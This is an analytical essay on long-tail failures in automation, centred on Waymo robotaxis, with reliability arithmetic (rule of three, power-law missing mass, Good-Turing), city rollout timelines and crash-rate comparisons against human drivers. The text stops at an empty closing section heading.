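# Why automation stalls in long-tail environments, and what that predicts for general AI

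## What a long tail is and how automation lives with one

Anyone with a phone can hail a driverless taxi in central Phoenix, Arizona, but not in a small Minnesota town, although a pilot program in that state has tried automated shuttles on rural roads. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its driverless service in Phoenix first. CBS News counted five cities in late 2025, and by autumn 2026 the company served more than a dozen metropolitan areas. "Driverless" usually means that no one in the vehicle could take over, though staff elsewhere may help it.

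Researchers often attribute gaps like this one to a long tail, a large number of situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of what a system meets. The rest are common cases, a few types of situation that come up all day. For a taxi, these include following a lane, stopping at a red light and waiting for someone to cross. The tail includes a flooded underpass or, in an example Waymo gives from its own driving, a construction zone in the middle of a marathon.

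The long tail also includes the police maneuver known as a traffic break. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes one on Interstate 280 near San Francisco on November 6, 2026. Highway patrol officers were holding traffic behind their cars to clear debris from the road. A driverless Waymo approached the stopped line, edged toward a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved to close the gap. The taxi then returned to its lane. Most human drivers who had never seen a traffic break would still have worked out what the police wanted.

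Office work has long tails too. Software that pays a company's suppliers mostly receives invoices in a few familiar layouts. But one supplier sends a photograph of a handwritten bill, and another sends a single invoice for three orders with last month's refund already subtracted. Each of these oddities is rare, but a large firm gets some kind of oddity every day.

The term "long tail" has no settled definition. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) notes that people discuss the "long-tail challenge" without defining it clearly, and usually mean a seemingly endless supply of unlikely but dangerous driving scenes. Waymo has quantified its own tail. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), Xu, Lin and colleagues used hand-written rules and AI models to search 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for hard scenes in categories such as construction, debris, cyclists and special vehicles. The search kept 6,888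 miles, about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers then rejected about 70 percent of those, leaving 0.03 percent of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,000.

Even this small share would come to about 1,200 miles of such driving every week, because Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The true share is probably higher. Rules find mainly what somebody thought to write a rule for, and the logs come from places where Waymo already drives, which could be quite different from a county road in January.

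*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a system may handle a rare case well even if it never came up in development. A driverless taxi that has never encountered a man carrying a mattress across the street will probably still stop for him. The trouble comes from the rare cases where behavior learned from common ones is wrong, and nobody can list those cases in advance.

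### What a demonstration samples

A demonstration ride is a small sample of driving, made up almost entirely of common cases. At the rate that Xu and colleagues measured, a ten-mile ride would most likely contain none of the scenes they were looking for. A flawless ride should therefore be expected whether the system handles the tail well or badly. The organizers usually also choose the route and weather, which biases the sample further. A company that runs taxis all year has to operate in whatever conditions arise, including floods. A demonstration of invoice software on fifty tidy invoices has the same problem as the demonstration ride.

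Formal tests can have this weakness too. Xu and colleagues note that the public datasets for testing driving software consist mainly of ordinary scenes. Earlier studies had found that a program could score well on one of them, nuScenes, by extending the car's recent path forward, without any camera images. This works because on most stretches of road the next few seconds look much like the last few.

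A long record without failures is better evidence than a single ride without one, but the number of miles needed grows quickly as the failures get rarer.

### Four ways to live with a tail

Since nobody can prepare a system for every case, its builders have to decide what happens with the cases it cannot handle. They can restrict its domain, make it stop safely, have it ask a person, or accept some errors.

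Restricting the domain means keeping the system away from situations in which it might fail. In automated driving, the operational design domain is the set of places, roads, speeds, hours and weather in which a system's makers designed it to work properly. The standard scale of driving automation, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from level 0 to level 5. US regulators have adopted SAE's terms. A level 4 feature drives by itself only when certain limited conditions hold, while a level 5 feature does so under all conditions. Neither requires a person to take over, according to SAE International's plain-language chart (2021), so the two levels differ only in their domain. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) found level 4 taxi services in certain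 cities in four states and no level 5 automation anywhere.

A level 4 domain can cover a wide range of driving conditions. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which covers California, includes freeways, city streets and rural roads, at every speed limit and every hour of the day, in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. The accompanying map is a tighter limit, because California's approval applies only inside the mapped area. Waymo validates its system again before starting driverless operation in any new area.

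A domain can also shrink within a day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, describes an empty Waymo that came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on April 20, 2026. Its sensors detected the water, and it slowed down but drove on. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles, with this restriction as the interim remedy while engineers worked on a final one.

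A system will still meet cases inside its domain that it cannot handle. Its fallback is how it responds to them, which may be to stop, refuse the job or pass it to a person. For a car, stopping safely means reaching what engineers call a minimal risk condition. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

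A car that stops safely can still hold up everyone else. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several robotaxis caused traffic jams during a November storm because they could not get through flooded streets. When invoice software sets aside an unusual bill, the supplier waits perhaps a day. This difference in the consequences of stopping largely explains why a long tail that is only a nuisance in one line of work can prevent automation in another.

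Robotaxi companies call the third option, asking a person, remote assistance. When a vehicle's software cannot determine what to do, office staff respond to its queries or suggest an action. They do not normally steer. At Waymo, the car sends a request, an agent replies with advice, and the software can use the advice or reject it. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week. That allows less than two minutes of an agent's time per ride, so people cannot be doing much of the ordinary driving.

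How often the cars call for help is still unknown. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, and all seven refused to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Remote agents also make mistakes. Markey's staff cite a federal investigation which found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

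The last option is to accept the errors, as we do with human driving. An estimated 39,345 people died in US traffic crashes in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, and states still issue driver's licenses. Builders of automated systems can make the same choice where mistakes do little harm, as with a spam filter. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulators may well hold a machine to a stricter standard than a person. The traffic break on I-280 hurt nobody, yet the California DMV suspended all of Waymo's freeway driving in the state from November 11 (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*). The DMV also cited an earlier episode in a construction zone.

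### Stall, delay and confinement

A company may need these workarounds for a few years or permanently, and forecasts about automation depend mostly on which. In a stall, the failure rate stops falling, or falls too slowly to matter, before it reaches the level the job requires. In a delay, the failure rate reaches that level, but later than early demonstrations suggested. A third possibility is confinement, in which the system reaches the required level inside a restricted domain, but the domain stops growing before it covers the whole job.

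Whether a system is improving too slowly to matter depends on how long it takes to reach the failure rate it needs. Suppose it has to cut its failures tenfold. If the failure rate halves every year, the cut takes a little over three years. If the rate falls by 5 percent a year, the cut takes about 45 years. (For a yearly fall of a fraction *r*, it takes ln 10 divided by −ln(1 − *r*) years.) Anyone planning a business or a career can treat the second system as stalled, even though it is still improving.

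Two measurements, taken over several years, distinguish a stall, a delay and confinement. They are the failure rate inside a fixed domain and the size of the domain in which the system meets the required rate. In a stall, the failure rate levels off above the required rate even as the system gains experience. In a delay, the failure rate falls and the domain grows, and the case for delay is stronger when each new area takes less work than the one before. Under confinement, the failure rate inside the domain is good enough, but the domain doesn't grow, and the same kinds of places and weather stay outside it year after year.

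The domain has to be fixed because a company can lower its failure rate just by shrinking the domain. After Waymo's flood restriction, its cars should have met fewer flooded roads, and so failed on fewer, even if its software handled water no better. The count should include safe stops and calls for help as well as crashes, because otherwise a company could turn its failures into requests to remote staff and appear to have solved them. The companies don't disclose the number of these requests, so outsiders have to judge driving on incomplete evidence.

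Faults that come back after a repair are another sign of a stall. The California DMV gave roughly this reason for its freeway order. Waymo had already withdrawn from freeways and changed its software after the construction-zone episode in May, but the agency still saw "recurring incursions by its vehicles." The construction-zone and traffic-break incidents could be the same unsolved problem, a failure to recognize a closed road, or two separate problems from a long tail. Either way, a repeat within six months is too little data to show that improvement has leveled off.

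Waymo's history in Phoenix is a good reason to be patient with this test. Full Stack Economics' 2022 article *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* recounts that Waymo announced rides for ordinary customers in the Phoenix suburbs in 2017, launched a commercial service with safety drivers in 2018 and removed the drivers in 2020. Almost five years after the first announcement, it still served only a small part of the Phoenix area. Around 2017 many people had expected self-driving technology to be widely available by 2021, but by 2022 many thought it was decades away. An observer could fairly have called the service confined then, but it has since spread to other cities, so "delay" now looks like the better word for urban taxis.

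The same article has a less technical explanation for the slow start. Wide, sunny suburban streets are easy to drive on, but they make a poor taxi market because customers are spread out and nearly everyone owns a car. A small Minnesota town is an even worse market, and might have no robotaxis even if the software could handle every road in the county. Laws can also keep robotaxis out. Barmann notes that New York State does not allow driverless vehicles at all. An area without service is evidence about the tail only if failures keep the cars out, which we can check by looking at what happened when somebody tried to run driverless cars there.

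## The arithmetic of rare events

Two simple calculations help in judging whether a system that fails on rare cases has stalled or is only late. The first gives the amount of driving needed to show that a kind of failure is rare. The second estimates how quickly a system runs out of new situations, and so how fast its failure rate should fall with experience. Both apply to processing invoices as well as to driving.

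### Showing that a failure is rare

If a system has the same chance *p* of failing on every trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a system does get through all *n*, statisticians rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any *p* that makes this chance less than 5 percent. The borderline *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the borderline *p* is about 3/*n*.

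Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred invoices without an error show only that the error rate is below about 1 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take "no deaths so far" to mean "no risk". A surgeon with 50 operations and no deaths can rule out only a death rate above about 6 percent.

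In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*. The US death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Reported injuries occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so showing the same for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one.

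The test requires 275 million miles if no one dies along the way, and about 435 million if there is one death. Harder tests require more. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths. Showing that cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, takes 11 billion miles, and showing that they are 5 percent safer takes 215 billion. The human benchmark also changes over time; the US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

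*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the RAND estimate, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are very few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which doesn't use the bell curve, but it does matter for cars that are far safer than people. For a car with 80 percent fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock's bell-curve formula gives about 78 million miles. But a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 43 percent chance of driving that far without killing anyone, so a clean record over that distance would prove little.

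Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could drive these distances before putting the cars on sale, and they recommended pilot services with rules that change as the evidence comes in. That is roughly what happened. Waymo reported four million miles a week in February 2026. At that rate, a fleet carrying paying passengers covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 8.8 billion miles would still take about 42 years.

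Some specialists now distrust comparisons between self-driving cars and the average human driver. In a December 2025 mailing-list thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, raised several problems with them. Companies may compare driving in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones, and a good average can hide a higher risk for some group of people. A reply in the thread defended the RAND report as correct arithmetic on a deliberately crude question, consistent with older results about testing ultra-reliable software. Koopman's points don't change the arithmetic, but they limit what 275 million fatality-free miles would prove.

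### Running out of surprises

The rule of three counts all failures together, so it doesn't show how fast a system will improve. That depends on how many different kinds of failure there are. *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman's 2018 slides for a NASA workshop, illustrates this with two imaginary cars. Each meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles and drives a billion test miles while engineers fix every surprise that turns up.

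Suppose two self-driving cars each meet a surprise about once per million miles. The first faces 100 types of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles it meets each type about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second faces 100,000 types, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. In a billion miles it meets only about 1 percent of them, and after the engineers fix those, it still meets a surprise about every 1.01 million miles.

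Real tails are probably less uniform than either of these. A common model is the power law, in which the *k*th most common type of situation has probability *C*/*k*ˢ, where *C* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller exponent *s* means a heavier tail. With *s* = 2, the most common type makes up 61 percent of encounters, the second 15 percent, and the thousandth about one in 1.6 million.

After *n* situations, the chance that the system has not met a type with probability *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. This is close to 0 for types much more common than one in *n*, and close to 1 for types much rarer than that. As a first approximation, the system has met every type more common than one in *n* and none rarer. For *s* = 2, the borderline type satisfies *C*/*k*² = 1/*n*, so *k* = √(*Cn*).

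The unseen share is the probability that the next situation is of a type never met before, which here means the combined probability of all types past the borderline. The terms *C*/*k*² beyond a large *K* add up to about *C*/*K*, so setting *K* = √(*Cn*) gives √(*C*/*n*), or 0.78/√*n*. The real borderline is blurred, and replacing the sharp cut-off with e⁻ⁿᵖ multiplies the result by √π/2, which makes the unseen share about 0.69/√*n*.

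For other exponents, by the same steps, the unseen share falls as *n* to the power −(1 − 1/*s*). With *s* = 1.5 it is about 0.94 divided by the cube root of *n*. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014) give the general theorem, which they credit to Karlin, in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*. They call the unseen share the "missing mass".

| Situations met so far | Unseen share if *s* = 2 | Unseen share if *s* = 1.5 |
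|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 4.4% |
| 1 million | 0.069% | 0.94% |
| 100 million | 0.0069% | 0.20% |

Engineers call a tenfold cut in the failure rate a "nine", because it turns 99 percent reliability into 99.9 percent. Suppose for now that the system fails on every type it has never met and on no others. Each further nine then takes 100 times as much experience if *s* is 2, 1,000 times as much if *s* is 1.5, and a million times as much if *s* is 1.2. Differences in the shape of the tail that are too small to notice on a test ride can therefore determine whether a project is feasible.

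### Estimating the unseen share from a log

A company can estimate its own unseen share without knowing *s*. It divides the number of types it has encountered exactly once by its total number of encounters. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found this method while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War.

To see why this works, take a log of encounters in random order. The last encounter was of a new type only if that type appears nowhere else in the log. Since any encounter was equally likely to come last, the chance that the last one was new equals the fraction of encounters whose type appears only once. The chance that the next one will be new is nearly the same.

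With *s* = 2, a log of a million encounters would contain about 1,380 types, about 690 of which would appear only once. Dividing 690 by a million gives 0.069 percent, as in the table. A company can also use its log to estimate *s*. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that, for power-law tails, the fraction of known types seen only once approaches 1/*s* as the log grows. If half the types in the log have appeared only once, *s* is about 2. If two thirds have, *s* is about 1.5, and the company should expect slow progress.

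*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the unseen share accurately for every possible distribution. The Good-Turing estimate fails for some tails that thin out very quickly, but it works for heavy ones, which is where a company would want it. A bigger practical difficulty is deciding what counts as a type. A car may have met thousands of construction zones but only one in the middle of a marathon, so the estimate depends on whether that one counts as its own type. An engineer who sorts the log into broad types will get a reassuringly small unseen share.

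### From encounters to years

A system with *s* = 2 that meets 10,000 situations every year has an unseen share of 0.69 percent after one year. It gains the next nine after a million encounters, in year 100, and the one after that in year 10,000. The share falls by only about 5 percent in the tenth year and about 2.5 percent in the twentieth. To an observer, this would look like a stall, even though the system is learning from each new situation just as the model assumes.

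If the system's experience grows tenfold every year, each additional nine takes two years when *s* = 2, because it requires a hundredfold increase in experience. When *s* = 1.5, each takes three years. The wait for any given number of nines is therefore finite and can be calculated. In general, if experience grows by a factor *g* each year, each nine takes *s*/(*s* − 1) × ln 10/ln *g* years. If experience only doubles each year, each nine takes 6.6 years for *s* = 2 and 10 years for *s* = 1.5.

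The same system can therefore look stalled or merely late depending on how fast its owner expands. According to the essay *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, Waymo's fleet grew from 600 vehicles to about 2,000 in the five years to August 2025, or 27 percent a year. If *s* were 2 and miles grew in step with vehicles, a nine would take 19 years at that pace. By February 2026 the fleet had reached 3,000, and at the growth rate over those six months a nine would take a little under six years. These figures are not forecasts, since *s* = 2 is only an illustration.

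Fleet growth can also help only so much. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, by Kalra and Paddock's figure, about 14,000 times Waymo's pace in February 2026. With *s* = 2, driving all of those miles for a year would leave an unseen share about 120 times smaller than a year at Waymo's pace, a gain of two nines. With *s* = 1.5, the gain is less than one and a half nines. A company that needs five more will have to find the rest some way other than driving more miles.

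Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He recalled that Tesla got through two or three nines of reliability in about five years.

Karpathy's rule seems to contradict the model, in which every nine takes 100 times as many encounters. They can agree about time, because steady exponential growth in encounters makes every nine take equally long, but they differ on the amount of work. In the model with *s* = 2, the number of types a system has met rises tenfold with each nine, from about 140 at 10,000 encounters to about 1,380 at a million. If engineers had to fix each type separately, each nine would take ten times as much work as the last. Karpathy's rule can hold only if later fixes each cover many more types than early ones did, or if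 automated training takes over most of the fixing. His estimate comes from his memory of one project, and he wasn't sure of the number of nines.

### Where the model goes wrong

The model assumes that a system can handle a type only after encountering it, but people and most modern driving systems can handle some unfamiliar types. A car that handles 90 percent of unfamiliar types correctly has a failure rate only a tenth of its unseen share, so it starts one nine ahead. But if it stays at 90 percent, each further nine still takes 100 times the experience. To speed up progress, generalisation itself has to improve as the system learns. If the share of unfamiliar types that it gets wrong also fell as 1/√*n*, each nine would take only ten times the experience.

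Patel raised a version of this objection with Karpathy, suggesting that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense from scratch, while today's large models come with both. In his view, a car that understands people would not need special training to respond to someone waving it down the road. Karpathy was not sure how much of this the new models already provide, and said they are still fallible and have many gaps. Testing systems on types of events that their developers deliberately left out of training could narrow this disagreement.

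Simulation weakens the same assumption by supplying experience without driving. It helps most with types that engineers already know but cars rarely meet, since engineers can rerun one strange intersection a million times with small changes. It helps less with the unseen share because, as Koopman points out in his 2018 slides, a simulator tests only what somebody has thought of. Even a billion simulated miles will not expose a type that the simulator lacks.

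Simulators can, however, produce new combinations of familiar things. Fifty ordinary features of a street scene can combine in threes in 19,600 ways, and a simulator can generate all of them even if no car has encountered most of them. Focused testing can also reduce the number of uneventful miles needed to show that a car is safe. Mcity (2019), a vehicle-testing center at the University of Michigan, proposed concentrating tests on the scenarios behind the most common crashes, along with a check of ordinary driving competence and a set of deliberately extreme cases. Somebody still has to choose the extreme cases.

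Another assumption is that engineers permanently fix each type of event once the fleet has met it. If their fixes fail for types that make up one in a thousand events, the failure rate will level off near one in a thousand however far the fleet drives, which is a true stall. In 2026, Koopman cited reports that extra training had failed to make Waymos stop reliably for school buses. He speculated that faulty behavior is hard to locate and correct in software trained end to end, as a single network from camera to steering.

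Finally, the model assumes a world that does not change, but cities redesign junctions, manufacturers sell new kinds of vehicle, and police adopt new procedures. Suppose 100 new types of situation appear each year and a fleet fails on each the first time it comes up. If the fleet meets a million situations a year, its failure rate will never fall below one in 10,000. A fleet ten times as large fails on the same 100 types over ten times as many encounters, so its minimum failure rate is ten times lower. In a changing world, then, the failure rate levels off for a system that has stopped growing but may keep falling for one that is still expanding.

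These cases suggest plotting the rate of calls for help against total experience, with both axes logarithmic, instead of against the calendar. The progress of a fleet of constant size always seems to level off over calendar time. On the logarithmic graph, the power-law model gives a straight line, while failed fixes or a changing world make the line flatten toward a floor. Outsiders cannot draw this graph until the companies publish their counts of calls for help.

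### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) applied this arithmetic to safety. Many developers improve a car by letting it drive, waiting for it to fail and fixing the failure. Koopman warned that this cycle might never make the car acceptably safe if the surprises are spread over many rare types. The car would then need to recognize when it is facing something new and be able to handle it. At the time he presented the heavy tail as a possibility, and he put a question mark after the phrase on his NASA slide.

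By 2026 Koopman had become more confident, arguing in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that edge cases are, for practical purposes, infinite, mainly because ordinary things change their meaning in combination. A person with a hand on a stop sign's pole may be a resting pedestrian or a construction worker who will turn the sign to "slow" in a minute. A training set can contain thousands of people, poles and signs and still lack the clue that distinguishes the pedestrian from the worker. Koopman thought catching enough of these cases was "easily a decade away", if it could be done at all.

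His imaginary car with 100,000 surprises is the strongest illustration of this, but also the least typical, because every surprise is equally rare. Under a power law, the most common surprises come up first, so early fixes remove more of the risk and progress shows much sooner. Even the 100,000 types would eventually run out, with about 37 percent still unseen after 100 billion miles and 1 percent after 460 billion. But at its February 2026 pace, Waymo's fleet would need about 480 years to drive the first 100 billion miles, so any plan that relied on meeting cases one at a time would fail with a tail like that.

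Koopman also expects trouble to increase as robotaxi services expand, because more miles bring more edge cases. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer quoted in *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, said that something a person might experience once in a lifetime of driving happens to the fleet about every week or month. In the model, if experience grows tenfold in a year and *s* is 2, the unseen share falls by a factor of about 3.2, but the number of unfamiliar situations the fleet meets that year rises by the same factor. News reports of strange robotaxi incidents can therefore become more common while each ride gets safer. Cities still have to deal with those incidents, but counting them doesn't show whether the technology has stalled.

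Koopman concedes that developers don't need to catch every case, only enough to leave a risk that people will accept. He thinks the industry has already "admitted defeat" on doing this with software alone, because it relies on remote assistants. For that to be safe, the car has to request help when it needs it, the assistant has to understand the scene and have enough time and control to resolve it, and the assistant's mistakes have to be rare. He considers the first condition especially hard to meet, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they haven't learned.

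Companies would still want to solve that problem, because a car that recognised 99 percent of unfamiliar situations, and stopped or called for help in time, would cut its dangerous failures a hundredfold. With *s* = 2, getting the same reduction from experience alone would take 10,000 times as much driving. The support staff would have to grow with the fleet, though more slowly. In the tenfold year described above, calls for help would rise about 3.2-fold if the car called only about situations it had never met.

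## Robotaxis in mapped cities

Waymo removed the safety drivers from its taxis in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020, but it took about three more years to win full approval for a paid driverless service in San Francisco. It applied to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides in the state, on December 12, 2022, according to CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. The commission approved Waymo and a rival, Cruise, in August 2023. Cruise stopped operating later that year after safety and regulatory problems. According to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, passengers traveled less than half a million miles a month in the state's driverless taxis until mid-2024, and nearly five million a month by September 2025.

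In November 2025, Waymo served the public in five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gives a total of 14 cities after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in early September 2026. Other counts from the same week range from 13 to 15, and the highest treats San Jose as separate from San Francisco.

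Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but Bloomberg has estimated it. The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), a blog post based on those estimates, puts the fleet at 3,800 cars or more on September 1, 2026. More than 1,200 were in the Bay Area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, while San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had only dozens each. The service areas ranged from 350 square miles in Phoenix to 50 in Dallas, Houston, San Diego and Tampa, and totaled about 1,600. In late October Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles across five existing markets, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). Even with this expansion, the service areas cover only about 0.05 percent of the country's land, although a much larger share of Americans live there.

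By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). That is about 19 rides per car per day. The blog's estimate of four million a month is nearly twice as high, probably because it takes 1.4 million monthly rides as the Bay Area figure when that is roughly the total for all of California. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives a statewide total of 4.08 million for the third quarter, or about 1.4 million a month.

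Waymo has so far expanded its territory much faster than its ridership. Between February and the autumn, it went from six cities to about 14, but its fleet and weekly rides each grew by only about a quarter. California had about 357,000 rides a week in September, perhaps 70 percent of the national total.

### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo opens a new city in stages, starting with a map. In August 2026, Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported that the company would within weeks start mapping a German city's streets and running tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. A detailed map records things that rarely move, such as lanes, curbs and traffic signals. This removes part of the long tail before the service starts, because a strange five-way junction should no longer be a new case for a car that has a map of it.

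The software then drives with a specialist aboard who can take over. Before removing the specialist, Waymo checks the software's performance against acceptance criteria and assembles a safety case, a formal argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough to run without a driver. The first driverless passengers are employees. Waymo then invites members of the public from a waiting list, and finally lets anyone with the app order a ride. New types of road go through a similar sequence. In Dallas, for example, Waymo described driverless testing on freeways as the last step before offering freeway rides to the public.

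Waymo's announcements in 2026 give dates for the last two stages in several cities.

| Area | First public riders | Open to everyone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | February 2026 | August 4 | 5 to 6 months |
| Houston | February 2026 | August 20 | about 6 months |
| San Diego | September 1 | October 14 | 6 weeks |
| Tampa | September 1 | October 14 | 6 weeks |

The earlier stages have also become shorter. On July 8, Waymo was still preparing to start employee-only rides in San Diego, Tampa and Denver. Eight weeks later, all three cities had public riders. Waymo's plan to expand to Tampa was public by November 20, 2025, so the city went from announcement to public rides in a little over nine months. Phoenix took about three years to go from the first announcement to rides without a safety driver.

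This is the best public evidence that experience in one city helps in the next, but it is not conclusive because some of the waiting had little to do with the software. Waymo applied on January 28 for the expansion that included San Diego and got approval on August 14 (CPUC, 2026). It began carrying public riders 18 days later, so the launch date there probably depended mainly on the regulator. The time people spend on a waiting list depends partly on how many cars the company can supply. Waymo also has far more money and staff than it had in 2017, and can work on several cities at once. A better measure would be how many miles specialists drive in each city before they leave the car, but the announcements do not include it.

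### The comparison with human drivers

If Waymo's software had to relearn driving in each city, its crash rate should be higher in the places where it has driven least. Waymo publishes crash rates for the five areas it served in late 2025. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in those areas without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table shows crashes with any reported injury per million miles.

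| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin is about the same as in Phoenix, with less than a quarter of the miles. Its rate in Atlanta is higher, but is based on only about seven crashes, too few to distinguish it from the others. The human rate varies much more from city to city than Waymo's.

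Across all five areas, Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, 82 percent fewer than the figure of about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. It also had 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three instead of 58.

These figures depend on Waymo's estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had. Waymo takes its own crashes from reports that federal regulators require and counts them regardless of fault. For human drivers, it divides the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles such vehicles drove in the same counties, excluding freeways. It then raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because people do not report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since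 crash rates are usually higher in dense districts.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower. The location weighting matters more, and it partly addresses Koopman's complaint about unfair comparisons with human averages. It does not account for time of day, because there is too little data on when people drive.

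Empty cars may also bias the comparison, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. To account for the old cars, a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re also compared Waymo with newer vehicles. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90 percent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

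Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, has a different objection. He told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so miles from several years ago come from a system that no longer exists. Waymo answers that recent miles dominate the total because its fleet has grown so much, and about 51 million of the 271 million miles did come from the three months to June 2026. But in August, Waymo opened its new Ojai vans to all riders in three cities (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*), and it was already testing a Hyundai model with specialists aboard. The safety record is therefore good evidence about the service as a whole up to June, but weaker evidence about any one version of the software.

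An improvement over time would make the record more persuasive, but serious crashes are too rare to show one clearly. Waymo (2026) reported a reduction of 92 percent after 170 million miles, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported 94 percent after 220 million. If the human rate was about the same each time, all these percentages correspond to about three crashes. The fleet would have driven the last 100 million miles with hardly any new serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 21. Even if Waymo's underlying rate had never changed, all three crashes would have fallen in the first 170 million miles about a quarter of the time. Waymo also needs police reports to classify an injury as serious, and some reports may arrive late. With only three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent.

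Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for them because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It combines them with serious injuries instead. Its mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only to a fleet that has killed nobody.

Reimer thinks robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. An 82 percent reduction is about three quarters of a nine, and a 95 percent reduction is about 1.3 nines, so Waymo does not yet meet his standard.

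The comparison also covers only the places where Waymo has chosen to drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars stay on urban roads the company has already mapped. None of the five areas gets much snow. The data exclude freeways, where California suspended Waymo's driverless operations in November 2026 after incidents that injured nobody. An injury rate would have missed those incidents even if the data had included freeways. A car can misread a situation many times before anyone gets hurt, so it also helps to know how often the cars get stuck.

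### How often the cars need help

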